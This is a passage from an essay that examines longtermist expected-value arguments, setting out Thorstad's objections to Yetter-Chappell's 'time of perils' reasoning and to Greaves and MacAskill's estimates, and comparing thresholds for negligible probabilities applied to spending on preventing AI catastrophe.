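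This is correct, and Yetter-Chappell had allowed for it by adding that an opposite possibility might cancel the high stakes. Suppose someone gives a 1% credence to a future worth a million units and 0.9% to one worth minus a million. The first adds 10,000 to the expected value and the second subtracts 9,000, so only a tenth of the benefit remains. If the second credence were 1.1%, preventing extinction would do more harm than good in expectation. One forum participant argued that one large term can't determine the expected value until somebody has estimated the others. Yetter-Chappell answered that people need rules of thumb because their minds are limited.

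Another participant gave a reason to think the dystopian alternatives are less likely than the time of perils. People generally don't want humanity to die out, and probably never will, so they have a lasting motive to reduce the danger and keep it low. Nobody has a similar motive to bring about Thorstad's endless Christmas carols. This is the kind of evidence for the time of perils that Thorstad requested, though the motive doesn't guarantee success, especially when each country would prefer others to pay.

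Thorstad's second argument, which he had also made on the podcast, was that each use of the gambit lowers the combined probability. Defenders use a small probability to answer doubts about the time of perils, then about population, then about whether tiny chances should guide decisions at all. Multiplying five credences of 1% gives a probability of one in ten billion.

On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $100 saves a trillion future lives. Dividing that by ten billion leaves 100 lives, still thousands of times more than bed nets would save for the same money. On their low estimate, $100 saves a million lives, and the same division leaves 0.0001, far fewer than bed nets would save. Bentham's Bulldog starts from 10⁵² people, so dividing by ten billion makes little difference. The objection therefore defeats cautious versions of the ambitious argument more easily than extravagant ones,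 which is odd and a reason to ask where the extravagant numbers come from.

It also assumes that each 1% is the probability of a claim given that the earlier ones are true. Someone who learned that humanity had made itself safe for a million years might well think it more likely that humanity would also spread to other planets. Multiplying five estimates made without assuming the earlier claims would then repeat the multi-stage fallacy. Estimates such as 10²⁴ already include some allowance for doubt, so a critic who discounts them again for the same doubt counts it twice.

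Yetter-Chappell complained in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. Thorstad had written that Yetter-Chappell's main move was to assign nontrivial probabilities without new evidence. Yetter-Chappell said it was to correct an inference from "inconclusive" to "unimportant". He added that the 1% was only an illustration and that he hadn't been trying to persuade anyone who thinks the right credence is negligible.

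Yetter-Chappell's essay largely supports him, since it leaves readers free to give the time of perils hypothesis a negligible credence. But he also writes that the hypothesis "can (and should)" shape judgements of expected value, and the "should" follows only for someone who already gives it a non-negligible credence. To defend such a credence, he relied on his own sense of what is plausible and, in the later comments, on arguments by Carl Shulman. Thorstad was therefore wrong about the essay's purpose but right that it contains no evidence for the probability on which its practical conclusion depends.

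A critic in the same discussion argued that such probabilities need evidence. Suppose someone asks seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance, offering exponents of −2, −20 and −200. If 60% choose the right answer, −2, and the rest split evenly between the other two, the average answer is −45.2, far from the correct one. The critic concluded that a model shouldn't get a weight of 1%, or even 0.1%, just because someone proposed it. Yetter-Chappell replied that he had little to add if the critic didn't share his view of which high stakes are credible.

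### Probabilities too small to count

Some philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step by ignoring any probability below a threshold. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper describes the worry that it is fanatical to spend $1 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when spending it another way would almost certainly help many people today. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections to their view.

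Proposed thresholds differ enormously. In his December post, Thorstad listed thresholds of about 1 in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet), 1 in a million (the mathematician Émile Borel) and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2,000 trillion (the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton). Whether a project passes depends on the threshold, the level of risk, and whether one assesses a whole programme or a single gift. The chances below again assume that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes and that smaller sums prevent proportionally fewer.

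| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Chance that $1 billion prevents it | Chance that $100 prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad) | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 5,000 trillion |

With the 0.1% figure, the programme and the $100 gift both pass Monton's test, but only the programme passes Borel's, even though it may consist entirely of such gifts. With Thorstad's figure, both fail Borel's test and the gift also fails Monton's. Because the results depend on which figure is used, a defender who hoped to avoid arguing about the level of risk has to argue about it here as well.

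Greaves and MacAskill answer that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that their probabilities aren't so extreme. The risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride is about one in a million, and people who wear helmets to reduce it aren't considered fanatics. The comparison shows that one in a million isn't too small to matter, but cyclists know their risk from records of past accidents and face it repeatedly. Someone who rode 35 miles every day for 30 years would run a total risk of about 1%. Across millions of cyclists, helmets are practically certain to save some lives, whereas a programme against a single catastrophe will most likely make no difference to whether humanity survives.

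Thorstad grants that a threshold as low as Monton's may not stop the ambitious argument by itself, especially if one assesses many donors' efforts together. He expects it to stop the argument once defenders also discount for every doubtful claim they rely on. If the probability starts at 1 in 100,000, multiplying it by five further credences of 1% gives 1 in 1,000 trillion, about twice Monton's threshold, and a sixth takes it well below.
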